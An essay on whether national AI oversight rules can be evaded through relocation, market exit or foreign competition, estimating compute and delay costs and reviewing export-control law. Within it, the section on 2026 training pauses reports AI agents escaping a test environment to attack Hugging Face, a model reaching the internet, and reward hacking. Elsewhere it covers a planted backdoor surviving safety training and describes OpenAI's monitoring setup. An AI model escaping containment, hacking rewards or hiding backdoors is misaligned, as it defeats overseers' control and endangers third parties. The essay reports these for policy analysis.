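# Regulatory arbitrage and foreign competition as limits on national AI oversight rules

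## How foreign competition can undercut a national oversight rule

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging where or how one carries out an activity so that a stricter rule does not apply. Shipowners, for example, have long registered their vessels in countries with lenient rules. In artificial intelligence (AI), the problem arises when a single country considers an oversight requirement, meaning a legal duty on AI developers to use and pay for specified checks on a model during training or before release. The checks also take time. Domestic developers may be able to avoid the rule by moving, and it may never have applied to their foreign competitors. Opponents of such rules therefore tend to predict that the industry will leave or that another country, usually China, will take the lead.

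### What a requirement asks of developers

An AI model at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers adjust these numbers step by step as they process data. Training begins with a long run on a broad body of text and other material. In post-training, the developer then refines the model for particular tasks and behaviours. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage. Developers measure training in compute, the processing power used, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

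A developer can release a trained model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing the weights. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it.

Oversight proposals mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them more narrowly, as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It suggests training compute as a first filter for finding them, and mentions 10²⁶ operations as perhaps more than any model had used at the time. Developers seem to have crossed that level within about two years, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time.

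The case for acting before release is that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning during development, and users find ways around the safeguards on a released model. Copies can also spread, and once they are public, a regulator can no longer hold the model back for a check. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week, in breach of the terms.

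*Scalable oversight* is the name for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the difficulty for open-ended research tasks, where a person's approval of an answer does not show that it is correct. One remedy is to break the task into parts that people can judge. Another is to train a second model to examine the first, which takes compute. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a small coding model received 150 training updates in each of 80 rounds. When the researchers added an auditor model, the two split the updates equally, leaving 75 per round for the coding model. The auditor also had to generate text and run programs in a test environment, so the process took longer and cost more. The experiment used a small model and ran each variant only once, so it is weak evidence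 of what share a frontier developer would need to devote to auditing, but the developer would face the same kinds of expense. The developer must also pay staff to build the checks and interpret the results, and if outsiders test the finished model, its release has to wait for them.

Meeting a safety requirement can also reduce a model's capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the "alignment burden", B_r(N; m), as the amount of a stated resource that method m needs to bring a model of capability N up to a safety target for risk r. The target consists of a test and a tolerated failure rate on it. The "alignment tax" is the capability the model loses in the process, which can also be expressed as the equivalent amount of training compute. Under these definitions, nobody can say how much resource or capability safety requires until they have fixed the target, the method and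 the starting point. A law can avoid this difficulty by fixing the amount of the resource to be used, but then the resulting level of safety is left open.

For example, a hypothetical rule of that simpler kind could require developers of the largest models to use 10 percent of their training compute for oversight, then wait 60 days for independent checks before release. Training compute would include post-training, since developers could otherwise shift work there to reduce the amount counted. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, 10²⁵ would go to oversight.

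### Four ways competition can defeat the rule

First, a developer can relocate by moving staff, chips, money or training runs to another country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company wanting to escape the American government's leverage would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and that the president could block this under existing law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, nonetheless wrote in a 2025 submission to the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the line as part of the industry's case against regulation, but Anthropic was complaining about energy supply and the barriers to building it, so the line is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a safety rule.

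Market exit differs from relocation, although people often call both "leaving". In a market exit, the developer keeps training models elsewhere but withholds the product from the regulating country. OpenAI's chief executive raised this prospect in 2023, when he said the company might leave the European Union if its rules proved too hard to meet. OpenAI was an American company, so Europe would have lost access to a product while the laboratory stayed where it was. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) report in *AI regulation* that Google and Meta left China over regulatory demands, and that Apple and Meta held back AI models from Europe.

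A rule can also fail when every domestic developer obeys it. Foreign rivals without a similar burden may overtake those who comply, and the most capable models would then fall outside the rule. The example requirement creates this danger if a rival trails by less than the delay caused by the 60-day wait and the diversion of a tenth of compute. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report a belief in Washington that regulating American developers would be unilateral disarmament because China will not regulate its own. They reject that premise. Public-facing AI services in China must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that pre-release review and rapid development can coexist, but weaker evidence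 about the example requirement, because a duty to file differs from a duty to divert a tenth of one's compute.

Research on older industries gives some reason to doubt that rules do much competitive harm. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is limited, because a steelmaker with slightly higher costs keeps most of its customers, whereas a frontier developer that releases a few months late may find a better model already on sale.

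Finally, fear of these results may keep a government from ever adopting the rule, even if no company moves and no rival catches up. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying view that states should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds versions of this view in Washington and Beijing, though the evidence for Beijing is thinner because deliberations there are closed.

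A US decision in 2026 came close to a pure example of foreign competition undercutting an oversight rule. On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). The order would have imposed very little. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework under which companies would share new models with the government before public release.

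Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. Its opening section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. It is hard to tell how much of the cut came from worry about China and how much from ordinary lobbying. The example requirement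 is compulsory and asks for twice the period in the signed order.

### The game between governments and firms

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold arrange most of these moves into a game of three steps, which governments and firms can play again and again.

A government that decides to regulate normally begins with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police, agencies and knowledge of what is going on. Firms then either adapt their products or evade the rule by moving the activity to a country with lighter rules, while still hoping to supply customers in the first one. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities extended theirs when they began to prosecute any cartel that raised prices at home, wherever its members had made the agreement. Congress did the same in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after a court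 held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe.

When governments consider only their own territory, the game can end in four ways:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or thinks that policing evasion would cost more than it gains.
- Firms comply, because evasion is expensive or because they expect the government to extend the rule if they try it.
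- Some firms comply and others evade, and the government puts up with the products that break its rule.
- Firms withdraw from the market.

Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion fairly rare, even among digital businesses. How hard it is depends on what a firm would have to move. A car maker has factories that a state can seize, and its goods must pass through customs, while an online casino has neither factories nor physical goods. Frontier AI also reaches customers online, but training it requires buildings full of scarce chips, which tie developers down much as factories do a car maker. There is some disagreement about how long this will last. Lancieri and colleagues expected the chip shortage to ease and data to become the tighter constraint, while Redwood Research treats chips as one of the main things keeping American developers in place.

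The outcome changes once governments react to one another. Firms that move to a country can share the resulting profits with it through jobs and exports, which encourages it to keep its rules light. The article gives Ireland's treatment of technology companies as an example. Governments may also bend their rules to favour local industry. The result depends largely on how far countries disagree about the right rule and how much firms lose by making separate versions of a product.

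| Outcome between countries | When it tends to arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments accept some evasion | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Differences are costly, and governments can bridge them | Merger review |
| Unilateral imposition | Firms adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere, and other governments do not object | USB-C chargers |
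| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Online content rules |

For AI they predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments now regard the technology as a matter of national security. This forecast is based on a stylised model and past cases, and no estimates support it. The model also covers little about overtaking. It includes foreign developers mainly through their governments' actions, so a legislator cannot use it to work out how many months of delay would let a foreign developer overtake a compliant firm.

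### Where the model is trained and where it is sold

In a race to the bottom, each government weakens its requirements to attract or keep firms. Summarizing their work in the magazine ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded earlier AI safety measures, may have invited companies to shift operations to the United States. The opposite can happen through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. She observed that a large market with capable regulators can spread a strict rule abroad when firms find it impractical to make different versions of a product for different markets. After the European Union required USB-C chargers, Apple put the connector on its new iPhones worldwide.

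Under the example requirement, oversight during training shapes the model itself, so a developer that wants to sell one model everywhere bears the cost of that oversight in every market. But it can limit the 60-day wait to its home market by releasing the model abroad at once and at home two months later.

Which tendency is stronger also depends on what triggers the duty. Google avoided European copyright liability for Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence, and Europeans could still use the finished service. The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent a repeat by covering providers anywhere whose systems affect the European market, but it may still leave a gap. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training done elsewhere.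 According to Lancieri and colleagues, this gives companies a reason to train outside Europe.

A legislator writing the example requirement faces the same choice. In the table, sale includes offering a model free of charge.

| Developer | Duty triggered by training in the country | Duty triggered by sale in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and sells at home | Applies | Applies |
| Trains at home, sells only abroad | Applies | Does not apply |
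| Trains abroad, sells at home | Does not apply | Applies |
| Trains and sells only abroad | Does not apply | Does not apply |

If a duty applies to training within a country, a developer can avoid it by moving its training runs abroad and still serve the same customers. The duty also puts domestic firms at a disadvantage against foreign sellers in their own market. Applying the duty to sales instead solves both problems, because a developer can then avoid it only by leaving the market. But the regulator must find out how a company used its compute in a foreign data centre, and people can download an open-weight model without any seller in the country whom the regulator could hold responsible. Neither version binds a developer that neither trains nor sells in the country, which is also the rival that legislators fear will overtake domestic firms. To slow that developer, a government needs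 another form of leverage, such as control over the chips it buys or an agreement with the state where it trains.

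## Estimating what a training requirement costs in compute and months

An oversight requirement takes money, staff and compute, while the worry about foreign competition is about time. To compare them, a legislator has to convert these resources into months of delay. The conversion depends mainly on how fast compute is growing, because a developer that gives up part of its compute can make up the loss by waiting for more chips.

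### From a share of compute to a delay

Suppose the compute a developer can use for training grows by a factor g each year, and a rule diverts a share c of it to oversight. The developer keeps 1 − c of what it would have had. To get back to the full amount, its supply has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c), and the time this takes is:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the rule takes 10 percent of compute and compute grows fivefold a year, compute has to grow by a factor of 1.11 to make up the loss, which takes about 0.8 months.

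| Share diverted | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 days | 1.4 days |
| 10 percent | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 50 percent | 5.2 months | 3.2 months |

Both growth rates are assumptions. The higher one, thirteenfold a year, combines a fivefold increase in hardware with better algorithms that need 2.6 times less compute each year for the same result. One check is Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years of progress. That implies a g between about 3 and 10, and a delay of 0.5 to 1.1 months for the 10 percent share.

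With faster growth, diverting a given share of compute causes a shorter delay, but a fixed waiting period causes a greater loss of capability. Solving the formula for c gives the share of compute equivalent to a delay of d months, which is 1 − g^(−d/12). The 60-day wait in the example requirement is equivalent to losing 23 percent of compute at g = 5 and 34 percent at g = 13. In both cases, the wait is a larger burden than the requirement's 10 percent of training compute.

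### Delays that pass, repeat or accumulate

For a single model, the two parts of the example requirement add up to a delay of 2.8 months at g = 5 and 2.5 months at g = 13. If the rule covered only that model, the delay would happen once, and later runs could use the full supply of chips, which would have kept growing in the meantime.

If the rule covers every model, each comes out 2.8 months later than it otherwise would. The delay does not grow from one model to the next, because the developer loses the same share each time and can train the next model while outsiders check the last one.

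A rule that slows the rate of progress leaves a developer further behind the longer it applies. A developer that progresses 10 percent more slowly makes 21.6 months of progress in two years, which puts it 2.4 months behind. After four years it is 4.8 months behind. Some current proposals may work this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so the proposal would bind his own company.

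The table shows the estimated effect of the example requirement, calculated in each of these ways with g = 5. The last row adds the 60-day wait to the delay from slower progress, assuming that losing a tenth of compute slows progress by a tenth.

| How the cost behaves | Lag at the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens once | 2.8 months | None | None |
| Repeats with each model | 2.8 months | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
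| Slows progress | 2.0 months | 4.4 months | 6.8 months |

Small differences in wording can move a rule from one row to another. If the law barred a developer from starting a new training run until the review of its last model was over, each review would delay every later model. A developer that needs six months per model would then need eight, and would finish three models in two years instead of four.

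Developers already run checks between training and release, so only the extra waiting time counts as delay caused by the law. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the pauses of 2026, Anthropic had probably finished training its Fable 5.1 model well before its release and spent the last few weeks clearing it for release. If a developer already takes 30 days for these checks and outside checkers can work at the same time, the 60-day requirement in the example adds only 30 days.

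### Alexander's estimate for disclosure and testing rules

Alexander made his estimate in late 2025 in response to the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose its race with China. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test models for the ability to cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

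He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do this kind of testing, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Since companies pay higher salaries, he allowed $25 million for a developer to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1 percent. People working at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the requests he expected next, third-party audits and location checks on chips. A total of 1 to 2 percent would reduce a 10x American compute advantage over China to about 9.8x. By the formula, 2 percent is a delay of about five days at g = 5.

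This is a reasonable estimate for the laws he had in mind, although much of it depends on a multiplier from private conversations. It also depends on the size of the training run. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion run but 2.5 percent to that of a $1 billion run, so a requirement with a fixed cost is a greater burden on smaller developers.

Alexander's estimate does not apply to a demanding training method, because it covers paperwork and tests on a model that the developer trains in its usual way. The example requirement takes 10 percent of training compute, at least five times his total, which would reduce a 10x advantage to 9x. Adding the 60-day wait makes the loss equivalent to a fall to about 6.9x. Alexander acknowledges that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten rules of that size could change the outcome of a close race. He also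 thinks some safety rules could help the United States against China, for instance by requiring developers to protect their models from theft.

### What oversight methods have cost so far

The most useful figure from a frontier developer is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute monitored, meaning the compute used to run a model rather than adjust its weights. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (RL) training and evaluations with tools on its most capable models. In RL, a form of post-training, a model uses inference to generate attempts at tasks in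 a software environment, and the training process rewards the successful ones.

Applying the formula to this overhead requires knowing what share of a developer's compute the monitors cover, which OpenAI does not give. If they covered all of it, monitoring would take a sixth of the total, including the compute added for monitoring, and cause a delay of 1.4 months at g = 5. If they covered half, it would take 9 percent and cause a delay of 0.7 months, close to the compute part of the example requirement. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. If a law counted such monitoring as oversight, a developer that already did this much would need little extra compute to meet the compute part of the rule.

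Other methods appear to need much less compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic documents to the data for the first long training run, to give the model better tendencies from the start. This needs no new algorithm, and the paper reports an apparently marginal effect on general capabilities. At the other extreme, the auditor in the small coding experiment of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* took half of the training updates. Losing half of all its compute would set a developer back 5.2 months at g = 5.

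These shares may also change as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reanalysed public data on small language models trained to resist attacks. The compute needed to bring the attackers' success rate below 10 percent grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute for this training. If the total budget grew in proportion to model size, the share needed for this training would fall by about 60 percent. If the trend held at the frontier, a rule that fixed the share at 10 percent of the budget would become more generous for this risk over time.

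That may not hold, because the paper shows that fits on small models can underestimate growth at larger sizes, and it makes no claim about frontier systems. Its estimate for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 0.89, but this was too uncertain to show that the share falls at all. In another test, the researcher planted a hidden behaviour, activated by a trigger, in models of five sizes. Safety training that did not use the trigger failed to remove the behaviour from four of them, so a developer could meet a spending rule and leave the problem in place.

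None of these figures covers debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. A legislator who wanted to require it would first have to ask developers to do trial runs.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026 for safety reasons, which gives some direct evidence of what delays look like in practice.

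| Developer and time | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | RL training of Mythos Preview, rolled back to an earlier point | 3 days lost |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal inference of its frontier models | 11 days |
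| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's two-week summer pause followed an incident in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some training was delayed for longer than two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller runs in September. Another pause began in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after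 security overhaul* (2026) reports.

The two pauses total 25 days, about the same as the delay from diverting 10 percent of compute at g = 5. They may have set OpenAI's models back by less than that, because smaller-scale work continued after the summer pause and the company could put idle chips to other uses.

Anthropic's earlier interruptions were mostly for repairs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded the three days in February after seeing signs of reward hacking, where a model earns rewards without doing the task. In April it stopped changing its RL environments while it rebuilt the system behind them, and it flagged faults in more than 10 percent of those in use. The faults included broken tasks as well as safety problems, so some of that month probably went on work that would improve the models anyway.

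The delay in November is closer to what a legal requirement would impose, because no incident had forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At g = 5, a six-week delay is equivalent to 17 percent of compute. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that pretraining will not begin before January.

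The actual loss may be smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller research projects are continuing and will offset only part of the delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's original schedule, and a regulator would have the same difficulty measuring the delay a law causes.

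### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that all of a developer's compute goes into one large training run. But most of it goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a developer could protect the run by cutting experiments instead. If the final run used a fifth of all compute, for example, the developer would have to cut experiments by about 3 percent to meet the 10 percent requirement and keep the run at full size. The next model would then be delayed only by the 60-day wait, but the developer would find fewer improvements to its algorithms, and this loss could accumulate.

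Staff may be harder to replace than chips. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It also took researchers off pretraining and RL. UA.News reports that dozens more engineers left capability work during the November delay and that over 100 other employees were following. A rule stated as a share of compute doesn't account for reassigned staff, who could be a larger burden than the compute for a developer with plenty of chips and few people who understand oversight.

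The length of a delay is also uncertain when it depends on what the checks find. At OpenAI, staff who receive a serious alert from the monitoring system are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An estimate of the compute and time that monitoring takes must therefore include every run stopped by mistake, which a single figure for c cannot capture. Amodei gave six weeks as a minimum, and according to UA.News he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with security by January.

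Finally, the formula assumes a steady rate of growth that does not depend on the AI models themselves. If AI systems do more of the research, delaying one model also delays the work it would have done on its successor, so the lag could grow with each model instead of staying the same. The evidence that AI systems are already speeding up progress in this way is mixed. IFP, an American policy institute, notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from AI-assisted research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the 60-day wait would set a developer back by more than two months, especially if the developer could not use the model for its own research while it waited.

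## Judging whether developers would move abroad

The example requirement would delay each model by about 2.8 months, so a developer considering a move has to weigh that delay against what it would lose by leaving. To escape its home government's authority altogether, it would have to take its staff, money and model weights abroad and find enough chips and data centres there to keep training. It would also need suppliers that its home government could not cut off. If the rule covered only training inside the country, moving the training runs would be enough.

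### Where developers keep their chips, staff and money

Most AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 went there and about 10 percent went to China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share in 2025 at less than 5 percent. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

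Some developers rent their chips from these companies, so they could not take the chips abroad. Leicht notes in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one American project in early 2026. The European Union's entire public supercomputing programme had about 57,000 AI chips.

A developer that gave up its American capacity would have to wait for someone to build a replacement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a large data centre takes from project approval to first operation:

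| Country | Months to first operation | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 2 months faster |
| United States | 24 | – |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 10 months slower |
| South Korea | 40 | 16 months slower |
| Germany | 42 | 18 months slower |

These are rough estimates for a 100-megawatt site, which is smaller than those now used for frontier training. They leave out early planning and the year or so a site needs to reach full capacity. Even in the Emirates, the 22-month wait would be almost eight times the 2.8 months the developer was trying to avoid. If the requirement slowed progress so that the lag grew by 1.2 months a year, the lag would still take more than 16 years to reach 22 months.

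The other assets are physically easier to move. Staff can take jobs abroad, and weights are files that a company can copy over a network. Raising money abroad is harder, because American capital markets are much deeper. Leicht points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to do so before OpenAI did, and that a move would have forced it to start again on a smaller exchange. Developers almost everywhere depend on the same supplier for new chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

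### Why Redwood Research expects American developers to stay

Redwood Research argues that the president could stop a frontier developer from leaving, probably would, and would not need Congress to do it.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which the Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology, already cover AI chips. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, so a developer would need permission to ship its hardware abroad.

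The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president broader powers. Once he has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company can hardly move abroad without dealing with foreign banks, landlords or governments, so the president could freeze its funds and stop it from transferring its model weights. Anyone who broke these restrictions could go to prison.

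A developer that left its chips behind and started again abroad would need new ones. Chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the developer. International banks would face similar pressure, since almost all of them do business in the United States. The developer also couldn't prepare in secret, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees and move millions of chips.

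The post concludes that developers cannot gain leverage by threatening to relocate. Leicht reaches much the same conclusion, mainly on commercial grounds. He thinks Anthropic depends so heavily on American compute and investors that a foreign offer would give it no leverage, even before the US government retaliated.

### Courts, presidents and gradual moves

The legal argument is strong for chips and less certain for everything else. One reader replied to the post that a company could move to Europe and keep renting data centres in the United States. Leicht thinks the government could restrict such remote access, but its authority to do so is open to challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In November 2026 the department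 issued a rule on remote access by Chinese companies, after supporting a bill that would have given it clearer authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the department's powers.

Courts have also limited the use of IEEPA. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research considers that case different because tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a departure is a prohibition. The 2020 litigation over TikTok may be a closer precedent. Federal judges halted restrictions on the app partly because IEEPA exempts "informational materials". A developer could argue that model weights qualify, although the exemption does not cover material under certain export controls.

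Another reader doubted that any export restriction on weights existed. The Biden administration created one in January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licence requirement for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026.

But the government has shown that it can restrict particular models quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because there was a possible way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department withdrew the restriction 18 days later, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

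The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to them counts as a "deemed export." Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading developers are foreign-born, and say the order shut most of these companies' engineers out of their own models. They probably overstate the order's reach, because many foreign-born employees are citizens. Still, a similar order could disrupt a developer's work well before the developer finished moving abroad.

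All these powers depend on a president who wants to use them. A reader of the Redwood post asked how its argument fits with Trump's willingness to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. The author took this as weak evidence of a more permissive government but gave several reasons to expect the government to treat a company's departure differently. Chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, and officials can defend them as a way of making other countries rely on American technology. The government can also stop the sales later, but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. The author added that a departure would damage the American lead more clearly than chip sales to China do. These reasons are sensible, but they are predictions about politics that can't be tested against any past departure. A president who disliked the oversight requirement might also have little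 interest in stopping companies from training abroad to avoid it.

Enforcement is imperfect as well. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. They did this over several years and through many intermediaries, which is much harder to notice than a well-known developer emptying its data centres.

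Gradual moves are a more serious problem for the argument. As one reader noted, over two years or more, where companies install new chips matters more than where today's chips are. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, today's chips would make up only about 9 percent of the total in two years, so a developer could shift most of its compute abroad without moving any existing chips.

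Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but current law does little to prevent them. The Biden administration's rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States is no longer in force. Exporting advanced chips requires a licence for about 45 countries, including five added by the November rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Most close American allies are not among the 45. Moving a company's headquarters is riskier because recipients with American headquarters are exempt from the licences for the five added countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

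### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states are the most plausible destination for large training runs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same data centre in ten countries, and the Emirates came first, about 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. The model rests on many contestable assumptions, and its baseline leaves out the 2026 war with Iran. When the researchers added the war, the Emirates fell behind the United States, by 1.7 percent if the war was short and 7.8 percent if it was long.

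Developers therefore already have commercial reasons to build in the Gulf, and a training rule could make building there more attractive. How much compute they would need to move depends on which compute the rule counts. If final training runs used a fifth of a developer's compute and the rule covered only those runs, the developer could move that fifth and leave its experiments and staff in the United States.

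Training abroad would let a developer avoid a rule tied to the place of training, but it would not put the developer beyond the American government's reach. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes how the United States' agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia aim to put American companies at the centre of the new infrastructure. Washington has also begun to control how foreign data centres use American chips after delivery. Under the November rule, a data centre that starts providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies needs permission even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A future government could impose a similar condition on developers that train abroad to avoid oversight.

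The Gulf is also unlikely to replace the United States soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11 percent of global compute in 2031.

### American states and the United Kingdom

Moving to another American state is far easier than moving abroad. The company needs no export licence and keeps its banks and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, but many AI chips are already in other states. OpenAI's Stargate site is in Texas, Anthropic's cluster with Amazon is in Indiana, and the largest AI data centre in the world is in Tennessee. A Californian duty that applied only to training within the state would therefore miss much of the training by Californian companies, even if none of them moved.

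The United Kingdom has many AI researchers, including those at Google DeepMind in London, but little of the compute that frontier training needs. Few large training runs take place there, so if it adopted the example requirement for training on its territory, few runs would leave and the rule would have little effect on frontier models. The country could still lose research jobs if companies moved staff elsewhere.

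### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied relocation most closely in polluting industries, where they call a country with lax rules a pollution haven. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared firms affected to different degrees by the Clean Air Act. The law led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries.

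Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, studied the effects of the Clean Air Act within the United States. Counties that failed federal air standards faced stricter rules. Between 1972 and 1987, polluting industries in these counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to those in other counties. Some of these jobs probably moved to other counties, which would make the national loss smaller.

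Like factories, data centres are expensive, slow to build and hard to move, so these studies are the best guide to where developers would put new sites. They suggest that foreign capacity would grow gradually, with larger shifts between places in the same country. The comparison is weaker for single training runs, because a developer with data centres in two countries can move a run between them much faster than a manufacturer can move a production line.

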